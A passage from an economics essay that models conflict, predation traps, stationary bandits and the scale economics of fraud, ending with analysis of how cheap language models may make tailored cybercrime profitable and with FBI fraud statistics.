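The model also gives some support to the positive-sum argument. If two equal agents each produce 1 per unit of effort, doubling A's productivity raises A's income by 0.12. Doubling the force of A's arms instead raises it by only 0.09, all of it at B's expense. So even without property rights, A may do better by learning to produce than by learning to fight. The comparison is only suggestive, because doubling one skill may be much harder than doubling the other. B, whose own skills have not changed, gains 0.38 when A's productivity doubles, about three times A's gain.

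### Pay that falls as productivity rises

In the example above, A's income rises more slowly than its productivity. A's income can also fall if the two agents' products complement each other. In section 5 of their paper, Skaperdas and Vaidya describe two people with the same tastes who both want to consume some fish and some corn. One can supply fish and the other corn. If property is secure and the two have equal endowments, the person whose good is worth more at the margin ends up better off. Without secure property, both divert some of their endowment into arms, and the winner takes all the fish and corn. The person with the more valuable good then gives up more by arming, so they arm less and end up worse off.

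To put numbers on this, suppose that each person has an endowment of 1 and that well-being equals fish^*w* × corn^(1−*w*), where *w* is the weight people give to fish. Consuming both endowments in full would be worth 1. At a weight of 0.5, the two people are in the same position, and each gets 0.50 with secure property or 0.25 without it. If tastes shift towards fish and the weight rises to 0.6, the results are:

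| | Fisher's income | Corn grower's income |
|---|---|---|
| Secure property | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| No secure property | 0.23 | 0.27 |

The shift in tastes raises the fisher's income from 0.50 to 0.60 if property is secure, but lowers it from 0.25 to 0.23 if property is insecure. In the insecure case, the corn grower gains even though corn is now worth less.

As historical evidence, Skaperdas and Vaidya cite warriors, knights and lords, who generally consumed more than the peasants who produced the food. They call the inverse relation between productivity and power a tendency, since the person with the higher income can also be the better producer. The historical pattern fits their model, but it also fits other explanations. Lords may have become rich because they inherited land and armed followers, rather than because they were less productive farmers.

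Skaperdas and Vaidya also cite Gonzalez (2005), who showed that agents may reject a superior technology even if it costs nothing, to avoid the strategic disadvantage of being productive. Their example is the water mill, which the Roman world used by the first century but which did not come into general use until the eleventh. Technologies can spread slowly for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that anyone rejected the mill on strategic grounds. But if the mechanism is real, it is a serious problem for the positive-sum argument, which assumes that agents want to become better cooperators.

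### The paradox of power

Agents can also start with unequal resources. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) argued that poorer contenders often improve their relative position through conflict, even though the richer side can buy more arms. A side with little to produce with has more to gain from fighting for a share of what the other side produces. In Hirshleifer's model, the richer side improves its relative position only if conflict is decisive enough, meaning that a small advantage in arms brings a large advantage in results.

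Let two agents be equally productive, each making 1 per unit of effort, but give the rich one 1.5 units of effort and the poor one 0.5. Solving the same model at two levels of decisiveness gives these results:

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Rich agent's arms | Poor agent's arms | Rich agent's income | Poor agent's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.17 |

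The poor agent puts everything into arms in both cases. At an *m* of 1, the rich agent does best by only matching this spending, and the two end up with equal incomes despite a three-to-one difference in resources. At an *m* of 4, the rich agent modestly outspends the poor one and wins most of the pool, so the gap in income grows to about 3.7 to 1.

Whether the paradox helps cooperators depends on who is rich. It protects poor victims from a rich exploiter, at least where conflict isn't very decisive, but it also helps whoever wants to take the wealth of a productive cooperator who has become rich. Any skill that makes contests more decisive, such as better aim or better prediction, shifts the advantage back towards the richer side.

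The paradox also holds under fewer conditions than the result about productivity. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that resources drop out of the calculation only because the agents are indifferent to risk and their contributions to output add up. If the agents dislike risk, or if each agent's work makes the other's more valuable, the side with more resources has the better chance of winning. The finding that the more productive side has less power holds for a wide class of contest functions and ways of producing.

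### Testing the model in the laboratory

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith ran the first laboratory test, reported in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (1998), with 279 subjects in 24 sessions. Subjects divided their resources between production that benefited both sides and a contest over the proceeds. The experiment included two levels of decisiveness for the contest. Some subjects kept the same partner throughout, while others met a new, randomly chosen partner each round.

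Durham and colleagues compared the subjects' choices with two predictions. One was the cooperative outcome, which gives the group the largest total income. The other was the Nash equilibrium, in which each side makes the best reply to the other's choice, as A and B do in the tables above. The results overwhelmingly favoured the Nash equilibrium, although subjects typically cooperated somewhat more than it predicts. Their choices were further from it when they had fixed partners, and also further from it in the sixteenth round than overall. Durham and colleagues suggest that subjects with fixed partners were learning to cooperate.

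Clarke and Sopher describe the experiment as support for the paradox of power, but the finding they mention, that more decisive conflict led to more fighting, is a separate prediction of the model. They also summarise a 2016 experiment by Lacomba and colleagues that gives evidence on who ends up with the money. In one version, the side that spent more always won, which is as decisive as a contest can be, and inequality between the subjects rose. In another, spending more only improved a side's chances, and inequality fell. This matches the role Hirshleifer gave to decisiveness.

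Clarke and Sopher's own experiment added bargaining. In each round, two subjects started with five units apiece, or with seven and three, and divided them between "defense" and a joint fund. They then made demands on the fund, which also included one extra unit to represent the gains from trade. If their demands were incompatible and neither gave way, a random draw awarded the whole fund to one of them, with odds that depended on what each had spent on defense.

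Most subjects in this experiment spent more on defense than a risk-neutral player's best reply. They also compromised more often than the theory predicts, in many cases when fighting would have earned them more. Yet the prospect of bargaining did not stop them from diverting resources into arms.

### What lets producers keep more

In all the models in this section, producers can't keep what they make, sign an enforceable contract, or leave for a better partner. A defender of the positive-sum argument can reply that most cooperation takes place under better conditions.

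#### Secure property

Suppose that A and B each keep a fixed part of their own output whatever happens, and only the rest goes into the common pool. The table shows the effect of the same rise in A's productivity from 2 to 3:

| Secure part of each agent's output | A's income | B's income | A's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 → 0.73 | 0.88 → 1.27 | 22% |
| Half | 1.23 → 1.72 | 1.05 → 1.39 | 59% |
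| All | 2.00 → 3.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 100% |

Securing half of the output is enough to put the more productive agent ahead and give it most of the gain from its new skill. B is also better off than it would be with no security, because both agents waste less on arms.

But someone has to provide the security. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Boyce and Bruner, 2009) models agents who can spend their resources on production, on guns or on protecting everyone's property. Guns help an agent keep its own output and take other agents' output. Protection also helps an agent keep its own output, but it makes taking from others harder, and most of the benefit goes to the rest of the group. If all the agents choose at the same time, none spends anything on protection.

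A king who taxes the agents and protects their property can end the conflict completely, but he also has the power to take the surplus for himself. Boyce and Bruner's historical example is William the Conqueror, who declared all the land in England his own. His survey valued the land outside the towns at £73,000, and £17,650 of this went to him and his family. He sometimes took back land he had granted and sold it to a higher bidder.

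Agents can instead commit resources to protection first and decide about production and guns afterwards. In Boyce and Bruner's model, this works only if production is valuable enough relative to the number of people. In the California gold rush, miners at first agreed on the size of claims at local meetings and helped each other keep out "claim jumpers". Between 5,000 and 10,000 miners had arrived by the end of 1848, and another 40,000 people came in 1849. Boyce and Bruner argue that the system collapsed because, with so many people, too few were willing to help protect their neighbours' claims.

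#### Enforceable contracts

If A and B could make a binding agreement not to arm, they would produce 3 instead of 1.5 when A's productivity is 2. They would still have to agree on how to divide the 3. If each one's outside option is its income from the arms race, Nash's solution gives A 1.37 and B 1.63. When A's productivity rises to 3, A gets 1.73 and B gets 2.27, so B still receives 64% of the gain. An enforceable contract helps both agents by preventing waste, but when the alternative is an arms race, the contract preserves much of the advantage B would have had in that race.

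Agents who can't agree to disarm may still settle without fighting, and the rule they use to divide the output affects how much they arm. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that if the parties divide it according to their chances of winning, they arm as heavily as they would for war. In their setting, Nash's rule, which gives each party its expected income from fighting plus half of what the two save by not fighting, leads them to arm less because arms affect a smaller part of the division. Suppose two equal agents each have one unit of effort, each unit of effort put into production yields one unit of output, and a fight would destroy half the output. If they divide by the odds of winning, each puts 0.50 into arms and ends up with 0.50. Under Nash's rule, each puts only 0.33 into arms and ends up with 0.67.

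Repeated dealings can sometimes replace a contract. In another experiment, Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues found that subjects who met repeatedly spent much less on appropriation, because some groups reached complete peace. Many of those groups fought heavily first, and reaching peace required costly signals. But repetition also has the drawback noted under deterrence, which McBride and Skaperdas (2009) model too. Without long-term contracts, caring more about the future can make parties more likely to fight.

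#### Freedom to choose partners

An agent that can leave has a better outside option. If A could work alone, out of B's reach, it would earn 2, so it would not stay in the common pool for 0.62. But leaving helps only if B can't follow. A peasant's freedom to stop dealing with a lord is of little use if the lord's soldiers can still collect the harvest.

Choice of partners also benefits the scarcer party, which may not be the one that contributes most. The designer and the manufacturer in the earlier example can earn 10 together or 2 each alone. If one designer can choose among many identical manufacturers, competition between them lets the designer keep nearly 8. If many identical designers compete for work from a single manufacturer, the manufacturer keeps nearly 8 instead, even though the designers are just as skilled as in the first case.

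#### The hidden assumption

The positive-sum argument has an unstated assumption that property is secure, meaning that what cooperators create belongs to them until they agree to hand it over. Its treatment of enforceable contracts is more explicit, because its defenders list the ability to make commitments among the cooperative skills. Freedom to choose partners can partly make up for insecure property, but only for cooperators who can get out of an exploiter's reach and have somewhere better to go.

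The comparison between cooperators and exploiters depends heavily on this assumption. In the first section's example, a cooperator who kept half of the added surplus gained 20 a year, while an exploiter with three victims gained 12. If the cooperator keeps only 22%, as A does when nothing is secure, it gains about 9, less than the exploiter.

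## How victims' holdings limit exploiters

Exploiters cannot take more than their victims have. For the positive-sum argument to work, this limit must also keep exploiters from gaining much as they get better at exploiting. The arming models in the previous section had only two agents. In a whole population, exploiters also compete with one another for victims, and people who see exploiters gaining a lot may stop producing and join them, which leaves less to take.

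*Destructive Creativity* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2003) presents a small model of this process. The model's core comes from *Why Is Rent-Seeking So Costly to Growth?* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1993), a study of why countries with insecure property, such as Peru and Equatorial Guinea, fail to grow at all. Murphy and colleagues define rent-seeking as any redistributive activity that takes up resources, which includes lawful lobbying as well as extortion. Mehlum and colleagues concentrate on extortion, with examples such as Russia, where criminal gangs controlled 40,000 businesses in 1994.

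### Producers, exploiters and the take

Everyone in the model is either a producer or an exploiter. A producer earns a margin on what it makes. An exploiter approaches one producer and demands part of its output as protection money. If several exploiters approach the same producer, only the first to arrive collects, so once exploiters outnumber producers, some of them collect nothing. Over time, people move to whichever activity pays better.

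The producers represent cooperators, although the model leaves out the partners they deal with. It also gives each exploiter only one victim at a time, so it excludes those who take a little from many people.

In this paper, Mehlum and colleagues take the size of the demand as given. *Predator or prey?* (2003), which presents a fuller version of the model, explains it. The exploiter demands exactly what it would cost the producer to defend itself, and the producer pays because fighting would be no cheaper. The cost of self-defence therefore normally limits what the exploiter takes, and the producer's holdings matter only when the demand is so high that the producer would rather close. Having more to pay with can make things worse for victims. Kidnappers regularly seize oil workers in Colombia and Nigeria, and Mehlum and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that ransom insurance has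 led kidnappers to demand more.

### Two stable outcomes and a tipping point

Let *g* be a producer's margin, *t* the amount an exploiter takes from its victim, and *p* the share of people who produce. Each producer's output is 1.

When exploiters outnumber producers, every producer pays up and keeps *g* − *t*. There are only *p* victims for 1 − *p* exploiters, so each exploiter collects with probability *p*/(1 − *p*) and earns *t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) on average. The two incomes are equal when

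*p* = 1 − *t*/*g*

When producers outnumber exploiters, every exploiter finds a victim of its own and earns the full *t*. A producer meets an exploiter with probability (1 − *p*)/*p*, so it earns *g* − *t* × (1 − *p*)/*p* on average. Now the incomes are equal when

*p* = *t*/*g*

With a margin of 1 and a take of 0.6, the incomes at different mixes are:

| Share producing | Producer's income | Exploiter's income | People move towards |
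|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.15 | Producing |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.40 | Neither |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 | Exploiting |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | Neither, until something disturbs the balance |
| 80% | 0.85 | 0.60 | Producing |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 for the first to try it | Neither |

Two of these mixes are stable. If everyone produces, everyone earns 1, and a lone exploiter would earn only 0.6. If 40% produce, everyone earns 0.4, and nobody can do better by switching. Mehlum and colleagues call this outcome a predation trap. The mix with 60% producers is a tipping point. An economy with slightly more producers moves to full production, and one with slightly fewer falls to 40%.

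The trap exists only if exploiters take more than half the margin. If they take 40% of it, producers earn more than exploiters whatever the mix of the two, and exploitation dies out.

A temporary shock can therefore do permanent damage. If everyone is producing when the police stop working for a few years, and 45% of people turn to extortion, the economy falls below its tipping point. It continues to slide even if the police return and the take goes back to 0.6. Hoff (2000) lists predation among such traps in the survey *Beyond Rosenstein-Rodan* and stresses that market forces need not lead an economy from the worse outcome to the better one. Everyone in the trap would be better off if all produced, but anyone who produces alone still earns 0.4.

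### Better producers and better exploiters

A change in skill changes the margin, the take or both:

| | Margin | Take | Share producing in the trap | Income of everyone in the trap | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.4 | 60% |
| Better exploiters | 1.0 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.2 | 80% |
| Better producers | 1.1 | 0.6 | 45% | 0.5 | 55% |
| Much better producers | 1.2 | 0.6 | 50% | 0.6 | 50% |
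| Both better | 1.2 | 0.8 | 33% | 0.4 | 67% |

Exploiters who learn to take 0.8 instead of 0.6 end up with half their former income. The higher take makes producing less attractive, so more people become exploiters and compete for victims until exploiting earns as little as producing. The reverse happens when producers raise their margin. Some exploiters switch to producing, and those who remain have less competition for victims. At a margin of 1.2, the trap and the tipping point meet at 50%. At any higher margin, the trap disappears and everyone ends up producing.

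In the trap, both groups get richer when producers get better at producing and poorer when exploiters get better at exploiting. This is the most favourable result for the positive-sum argument so far. The formal proposition in *Destructive Creativity* covers only the trap, and only after people have finished moving between roles, although the paper's introduction says without qualification that more efficient parasites hurt everyone.

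The model supports the claim about welfare better than the claim that cooperators gain more. When the margin rises from 1 to 1.1, each producer and each exploiter in the trap eventually gains 0.1. Their gains must be equal because the model assumes that people switch activities until both pay the same. It therefore can't show that cooperative skill pays cooperators more than exploiters in the trap.

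When the margin rises, producers get the whole benefit at first, earning 0.5 while exploiters still earn 0.4. But this depends on the kind of skill. If producers instead learn to make twice as much at the same margin per unit, and exploiters keep taking the same share of output, the exploiters' income also doubles at once. Everyone in the trap then earns 0.8, and the share of producers stays at 40%.

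The last row of the table shows a dual-use skill that adds 0.2 to both the margin and the take. Income in the trap is *g* − *t*, so it doesn't change. The larger margin exactly offsets the fall in the number of producers. Where everyone already produces, the same skill raises income from 1 to 1.2 but moves the tipping point from 60% to 67%, so a smaller shock can push the economy into the trap. In this model, a dual-use skill helps people in the trap only if it adds more to what producers earn than to what exploiters take.

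Reducing the exploiters' skill works the same way. If a police force cuts the take from 0.8 to 0.6, everyone's income in the trap doubles, but they remain in it. Cutting the take below 0.5 removes the trap.

### How an economy can grow out of the trap

Unlike the simple model, *Predator or prey?* by Mehlum and colleagues makes producers depend on each other as customers. Each modern firm has a fixed cost, and its profits add to demand for every other firm's goods. Production therefore becomes more profitable as it spreads, while exploitation benefits less from scale.

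Cooperators can therefore escape the trap in a way the simple model doesn't allow. The trap never exists when exploiters take little and always exists when they take a lot. At intermediate levels, it exists only while entrepreneurs are few, so an economy eventually escapes if new entrepreneurs arrive fast enough, even though many of them start out as exploiters. Richer economies can also have more exploiters per producer without falling into the trap. Law enforcement strengthens this effect because a rich economy can fund the same police with a lower tax rate, while in a poor one the necessary tax may make production unprofitable.

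Confidence that the economy will escape also makes escape more likely, because some entrepreneurs will then choose production even while exploitation pays better. Pessimism can lead people to become exploiters in an economy that would otherwise have prospered.

### Who can change roles

The asymmetry between better producers and better exploiters depends on people changing roles. Mehlum and colleagues test several versions of this assumption. In one, entrepreneurs choose a role for life, and the mix changes only as old ones leave and new ones enter. In another, they can switch freely. In a third, producers can become exploiters but can't go back, because of the stigma. The trap exists in all three versions, although the economy reaches it at different speeds.

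Acemoglu's *Reward structures and the allocation of talent* analyses a similar choice between productive work and rent-seeking, and also finds several possible outcomes. Which one a society reaches can depend on what earlier generations chose, so inheriting many exploiters is itself a disadvantage.

Some evidence suggests that the allocation of talent affects economic growth. In an earlier paper, Murphy and colleagues found that countries with a higher proportion of engineering students grow faster and those with a higher proportion of law students grow more slowly, as one would expect if engineers mostly create wealth and lawyers mostly redistribute it. But the correlation is weak support for this mechanism, because lawyers also draft the contracts that cooperators rely on, and fast-growing countries may offer engineers more work.

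The harder problem is that some people won't change roles, however profitable the change would be. Mehlum and colleagues acknowledge that assuming nobody has scruples is unrealistic, and suggest that some entrepreneurs are completely honest, some completely dishonest and the rest opportunists. They note that the trap keeps its properties as long as there are enough opportunists to have some in each role.

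Without enough opportunists, the result can reverse. Suppose that half the population would never exploit anyone and the other half are opportunists, all of whom currently exploit. With a margin of 1 and a take of 0.6, the exploiters earn 0.6 each and the honest producers 0.4. If the take rises to 0.8, the exploiters earn 0.8 and the producers 0.2, and there it stays, because the only people who could crowd the exploiters refuse to join them. The scruples of the honest half protect the exploiters from competition. (If more than 60% of people were that honest, an economy with a take of 0.6 could not fall into the trap at all, since it would always be above the tipping point.)

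A small dishonest minority also gains from better exploitation, up to a point. If 10% of people always exploit and everyone else currently produces, a rise in the take from 0.6 to 0.8 raises each exploiter's income by 0.2 and lowers each producer's by about 0.02. Producers still earn more than exploiters, 0.91 against 0.80. But once the take exceeds 0.9, exploiting pays better than producing, opportunists start to switch, and the economy falls into a trap where everyone earns less than 0.1.

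### Exploiters gain first and lose later

Even with enough opportunists, exploiters lose from their own skill only in the long run, as new exploiters arrive. In an economy with 40% producers, there are two victims for every three exploiters. When the take rises from 0.6 to 0.8, an exploiter's average income at first rises from 0.40 to 0.53, while a producer's falls from 0.40 to 0.20.

How much this matters depends on how fast people switch roles. If nobody switches for some years and then everyone adjusts at once, exploiters earn 0.53 until the adjustment and 0.20 afterward. Exploiters who discount future income at 5% a year come out ahead if the adjustment is delayed by more than about 19 years. At 10% a year, a ten-year delay is enough. A delay that long is plausible where people choose an occupation for life.

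An individual exploiter also has no reason to hold back, even if the adjustment is quick. If one exploiter among thousands learns to take 0.8 while the others still take 0.6, it earns 0.53 and the others earn 0.40. Its improvement has practically no effect on how many people produce. Every exploiter faces the same choice, so they all learn the new technique and end up with 0.20 each. In this Prisoner's Dilemma among exploiters, the limit on what victims have lowers exploiters' earnings as a group but doesn't deter any of them from taking more.

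### Income from outside

The limit also depends on exploiters having nothing else to live on. Mehlum and colleagues argue that exploiters who become too good at extraction can erode every incentive to produce, and that a society dominated by them can then survive only on income from other sources. The sources they list include natural resources, foreign aid, the plunder of unprotected areas, and trafficking in drugs, weapons or precious stones.

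A small extension of the model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose each exploiter receives 0.3 from outside, however many exploiters there are, and the margin is 1 and the take 0.6 as before. The share of producers in the trap falls from 40% to 14%, because exploiters need fewer victims to match a producer's income. The tipping point rises from 60% to 86%. If the outside income is more than 0.4, even a society where everyone produces will end up with no producers, since the first exploiter would earn more than 1. The exploiters then live entirely on outside income.

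Outside income also limits how far exploiters' earnings fall when they become too good at extraction. With 0.3 from outside, a rise in the take to 0.8 drives everyone out of production, but the exploiters still earn 0.3, compared with 0.2 without outside income. The extension exaggerates this benefit, because real oil revenue is limited and more claimants would mean less for each.

Mehlum and colleagues add that large outside incomes give exploiters a strong incentive to undermine the institutions that limit their share. They report that in their own cross-country research, countries with more natural resources grew more slowly on average, but only where institutions were bad. That fits the argument, though growth rates alone cannot show that exploitation caused the slower growth.

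### Roving and stationary bandits

Exploiters in the trap ruin their victims because none of them bears the consequences. An exploiter with no competitors does bear them. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) compares roving bandits, who plunder a place and move on, with a stationary bandit, who monopolises theft in one territory and collects it as regular taxes. He got the idea from reading about China in the 1920s, where the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his subjects heavily but also defeated a large roving band led by a man known as White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the roving bandits.

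According to Olson, a stationary bandit has an "encompassing interest" in its victims, meaning that it takes a large enough share of their output to care about the size of that output. Suppose a country's output would be 100 without taxes and falls by one unit for every percentage point of tax. A 90% tax leaves an output of 10 and raises 9. A 50% tax leaves an output of 50 and raises 25, the most any rate can raise. The bandit therefore stops at 50%, and its victims keep 25 instead of the 1 they would keep at 90%.

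The same interest leads an exploiter to invest in its victims. A ruler who gets half of any increase in output will pay for roads, irrigation or policing as long as each extra dollar spent raises output by at least two dollars. Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, not to a wolf that preys on elk. An exploiter that bears less of the damage has less reason to limit it. Olson observes that a typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's income-earning capacity, so it has no reason to stop seeking transfers until they cost society about a hundred times what it wins.

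The limit on victims' holdings restrains a stationary bandit but doesn't make exploitation unprofitable. The bandit takes a smaller share than a roving one and gets more in total. It also gains when its subjects learn to cooperate better. If their output rises from 50 to 60 and the tax rate stays at 50%, the bandit receives 5 of the extra 10 and the subjects share the other 5. Total welfare rises, as Dafoe and colleagues would predict, but the bandit gains more than any individual subject.

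A ruler has reason to show this restraint only while expecting to stay in power long enough to benefit from it. An asset worth 100 that yields 4 a year in tax is worth seizing for anyone who expects to rule for less than 25 years, even without discounting the future. A ruler who looks no further than next year will seize assets, repudiate debts and print money, and has in effect become a roving bandit again. Promises don't solve this, because an absolute ruler can overrule any court that tries to enforce them. Olson concludes that autocracies will rarely perform well for more than a generation, and that property is secure over the long term only under lasting democracies.

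In the Marginal Revolution blog post *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), Tyler Cowen doubts that stationary bandits are so much better than roving ones, because much of Olson's argument assumes that they maximise profit. Stalin and Mao were clearly stationary, but they were not seeking profit. Olson partly anticipates this objection when he writes that the social costs of autocrats come mostly from their appetite for military power, prestige and larger domains. But a ruler who wants a bigger army still needs revenue and so has some reason to keep his subjects productive, whereas one who aims to destroy a class of people has no reason to stop when revenue begins to fall.

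## Exploiting many victims at once

In the model of producers and exploiters, each exploiter took from only one victim at a time. An online fraudster, however, can send the same message to a million people and do well if only a few of them believe it, even if none of those few has much to lose.

Suppose an exploiter tries *N* targets, succeeds with a fraction *y* of them, takes *v* from each victim and spends *c* on each attempt. Its net gain is

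*N* × *y* × *v* − *N* × *c* = *N* × (*yv* − *c*)

In a hypothetical case, a cooperator gains 100 from each of 10 partners, or 1,000 in all. An exploiter tries a million targets at a cost of 0.001 each, succeeds with 1 in 10,000, and takes 50 from each victim. It collects 5,000 from its 100 victims and keeps 4,000 after subtracting the 1,000 cost of the attempts. The exploiter ends up with four times as much as the cooperator, even though it takes only half as much from each victim as the cooperator gains from each partner.

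The premise that victims' holdings limit the take is still true here, but the limit has very little effect. If each target owns 1,000, the million targets own a billion between them, and the exploiter takes 0.0005% of it. If victims had only 25 to lose instead of 50, the exploiter would still net 1,500. It has no reason to stop until the take per victim falls to 10, the cost of the 10,000 attempts needed to find one.

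The term in brackets is the profit on a single attempt, here 0.004. If it is positive, profit grows with the number of targets until they run out or somebody intervenes, but no number of targets can make exploitation profitable if it is negative. With these numbers, an attempt breaks even at a cost of 0.005.

### Talent and scale

In *The Allocation of Talent*, Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991) argue that the most talented people choose occupations where they can apply their ability on the largest scale. A surgeon can operate for at most 16 hours a day, but an inventor can put an idea into a product and sell it to a whole market.

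In their model, able people hire others, and their ability multiplies what their employees produce. Suppose output is *A* × *H*^α, where *A* is the organiser's ability, *H* is the labour hired and α measures how slowly returns diminish as the organisation grows. Doubling ability doubles an employee's pay, but it multiplies an organiser's profit by four if α is 0.5 and by sixteen if α is 0.75, because a more able organiser also runs a larger operation. The most able people therefore go wherever α is highest.

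If α is higher in production, the most able people start firms. Rent seeking then lowers income, because it uses up labour and draws in some less able entrepreneurs, but it doesn't slow growth. If α is higher in rent seeking, the people who would have been the best innovators become rent seekers, and growth is permanently lower.

Murphy and colleagues think that rent seeking has been the more rewarding choice in most countries, because rent seekers compete for a country's existing wealth, while an innovator captures part of one market for a limited time. Officials and armies can also often expand without legal restraint and stop private firms from expanding. The paper's examples are government service in imperial China and medieval Europe, and the chemist Lavoisier, whose main occupation was collecting taxes. These cases show that the pattern has occurred, but not in how many countries, so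 "most" is a judgement.

The link between growth and the numbers of engineering and law students, mentioned earlier, comes from this paper. Murphy and colleagues compared each subject's share of college students in 1970 with growth in income per person from 1970 to 1985. The table gives the estimated change in yearly growth, in percentage points, when a subject's share of students is ten points higher:

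| Countries and adjustments | Engineering | Law |
|---|---|---|
| 91 countries, adjusting for income in 1960 | +0.54 | −0.31 |
| 55 countries with at least 10,000 students, same adjustment | +1.25 | −0.65 |
| 91 countries, also adjusting for investment, schooling, government spending and coups | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| 55 countries, same further adjustments | +0.54 | −0.78 |

The estimates for law all have the expected sign, but only the last is statistically significant, and only narrowly. The benefit of engineering disappears in the full sample after the further adjustments. Countries with many engineering students also invested more and sent more children to school, so engineering may be a sign of a well-run economy. Murphy and colleagues concede that they can't treat the relationships as causal. They were also surprised that law enrolment had no significant effect on investment, because it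 should reduce investment if rent seekers mainly redistribute capital.

Enrolment figures don't measure how many people each engineer serves or each rent seeker takes from, so they can't show whether the chance to reach more people drew talent into either occupation. The model also fixes the share of profits that rent seekers take as a group, so a more skilled rent seeker gains only at the expense of other rent seekers. A fraudster who learns to reach new victims can gain without taking from other fraudsters.

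### Cheap attempts or costly ones

For most of the internet's history, an exploiter could reach a great many people or study a few closely, but not both. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) attributes this to how the cost of an attack grows with the number of targets. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, calls an attack scalable if its cost hardly depends on the number of people it reaches, as with spam. An attack that takes somebody an hour per target is not scalable.

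Mass spam reaches far more people than approaching targets individually. One documented campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If the spammer just broke even, a rival who spent an hour of minimum-wage work on each target could approach only 386 people for the same money. To earn as much as the spammer, the rival would have to make about 900,000 times as much per target on average, through a higher success rate, a larger take from each victim, or both.

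Tailoring spam raises its success rate, but not by nearly enough to pay for any human effort. In an experiment that Herley cites, 16% of people fell for a generic deceptive email and 72% fell for one that used personal information, 4.5 times the rate. For that improvement, a spammer could afford to spend only a few thousandths of a cent more per email.

The targeted attacker therefore has to look for people with far more to lose than average, and be able to recognize them. Herley concludes that most people escape individually tailored attacks, even if they neglect their security, because attacking them isn't worth the trouble. So victims' holdings did limit exploitation in a way that the third premise omits, because people with little to take were safe from anyone who had to spend an hour on each victim.

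Choosing targets is hard too. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), Herley considers an attacker who needs one attempt in 20 to succeed when only 1 person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack. The attacker has to find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. By comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley shows that as profitable targets become rarer, the fraction of them that an attacker can profitably pursue also falls steeply.

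*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Herley thinks cost is the main thing limiting attackers. Mass attacks get around this limit, but they are easy to notice, and attackers who all steal the same things drive down the value of what they steal.

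### How AI changes the cost of tailoring

Language models can read, write and look things up cheaply, so they may let an exploiter reach many people and study each of them. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) make this argument about financially motivated cybercrime in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They calculate an attack's value as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of preparing the attack. Because attacks required human effort, attackers used to have to choose between a large profit from one target, such as a bank, and a small profit from each of millions of victims.

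An invented comparison shows how much could depend on the cost of tailoring:

| Type of attempt | Cost | Success rate | Take per victim | Expected profit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical message | 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 0.004 |
| Tailored by a person | 7 | 1 in 100 | 500 | −2 |
| Tailored by AI | 0.10 | 1 in 100 | 500 | 4.90 |

A tailored attempt costs a person 7 and brings in 5, a loss of 2, so nobody makes one. If an AI is equally persuasive but costs only 0.10 per attempt, each attempt makes a profit of 4.90, more than a thousand times the profit per message when everyone gets the same one. A million such attempts would net 4.9 million. Tailored attempts would become profitable even if the cost fell only to just under 5.

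When Carlini and colleagues measured the costs in early 2025, much of this was not yet profitable. They searched half a million old emails from the energy company Enron for passwords. Conventional software cost $1.50, while the cheapest suitable language models cost $60 to $100 and found about twice as many passwords. The extra spending would be worthwhile if a password were worth more than $0.40. Searching for compromising personal secrets required a more capable model and turned up one extramarital affair. That search cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars for each of the 150 employees.

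Carlini and colleagues also spent $270 checking 200 little-used browser extensions for security flaws. The model found three serious ones, at $90 each, not counting the time people spent checking its many false reports. Companies with millions of users pay an average of $501 for a report of a similar flaw. A flaw in a program with fewer than 1,000 users is presumably worth much less to a criminal, and Carlini and colleagues judged that such an attack was probably not yet economical.

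Falling prices could change that conclusion. One small model found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. A hundredfold drop in cost would bring the search for compromising secrets below a dollar per employee. The measurements used the models and prices of spring 2025, so some attacks that lost money then may be profitable now.

Carlini and colleagues add that unreliable models are less of a problem for exploiters than for most users. If 10% of attempts fail because the model produced false information, the exploiter loses about 10% of the value. An accountant or doctor whose advice was wrong one time in ten would soon have no clients. But the exploiter's advantage holds only when each attempt takes little money or effort, because an exploiter who puts a lot into each target still has Herley's problem of wasted effort.

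### What the fraud figures show

The latest official American figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Reported losses reached $20.877 billion in 2025, up 26% from 2024. The loss per complaint varies greatly by type of crime:

| Category | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.88 billion | $20,699 |
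| Cyber-enabled fraud | 452,868 | $17.70 billion | about $39,100 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | about $118,500 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $0.22 billion | about $1,100 |
| AI-related | 22,364 | $0.89 billion | about $39,900 |

The "AI-related" label overlaps with the other categories and covers 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI confirmed AI assistance in $632 million of the investment losses, about 7%, and that the bureau thinks its AI figures may be too low.

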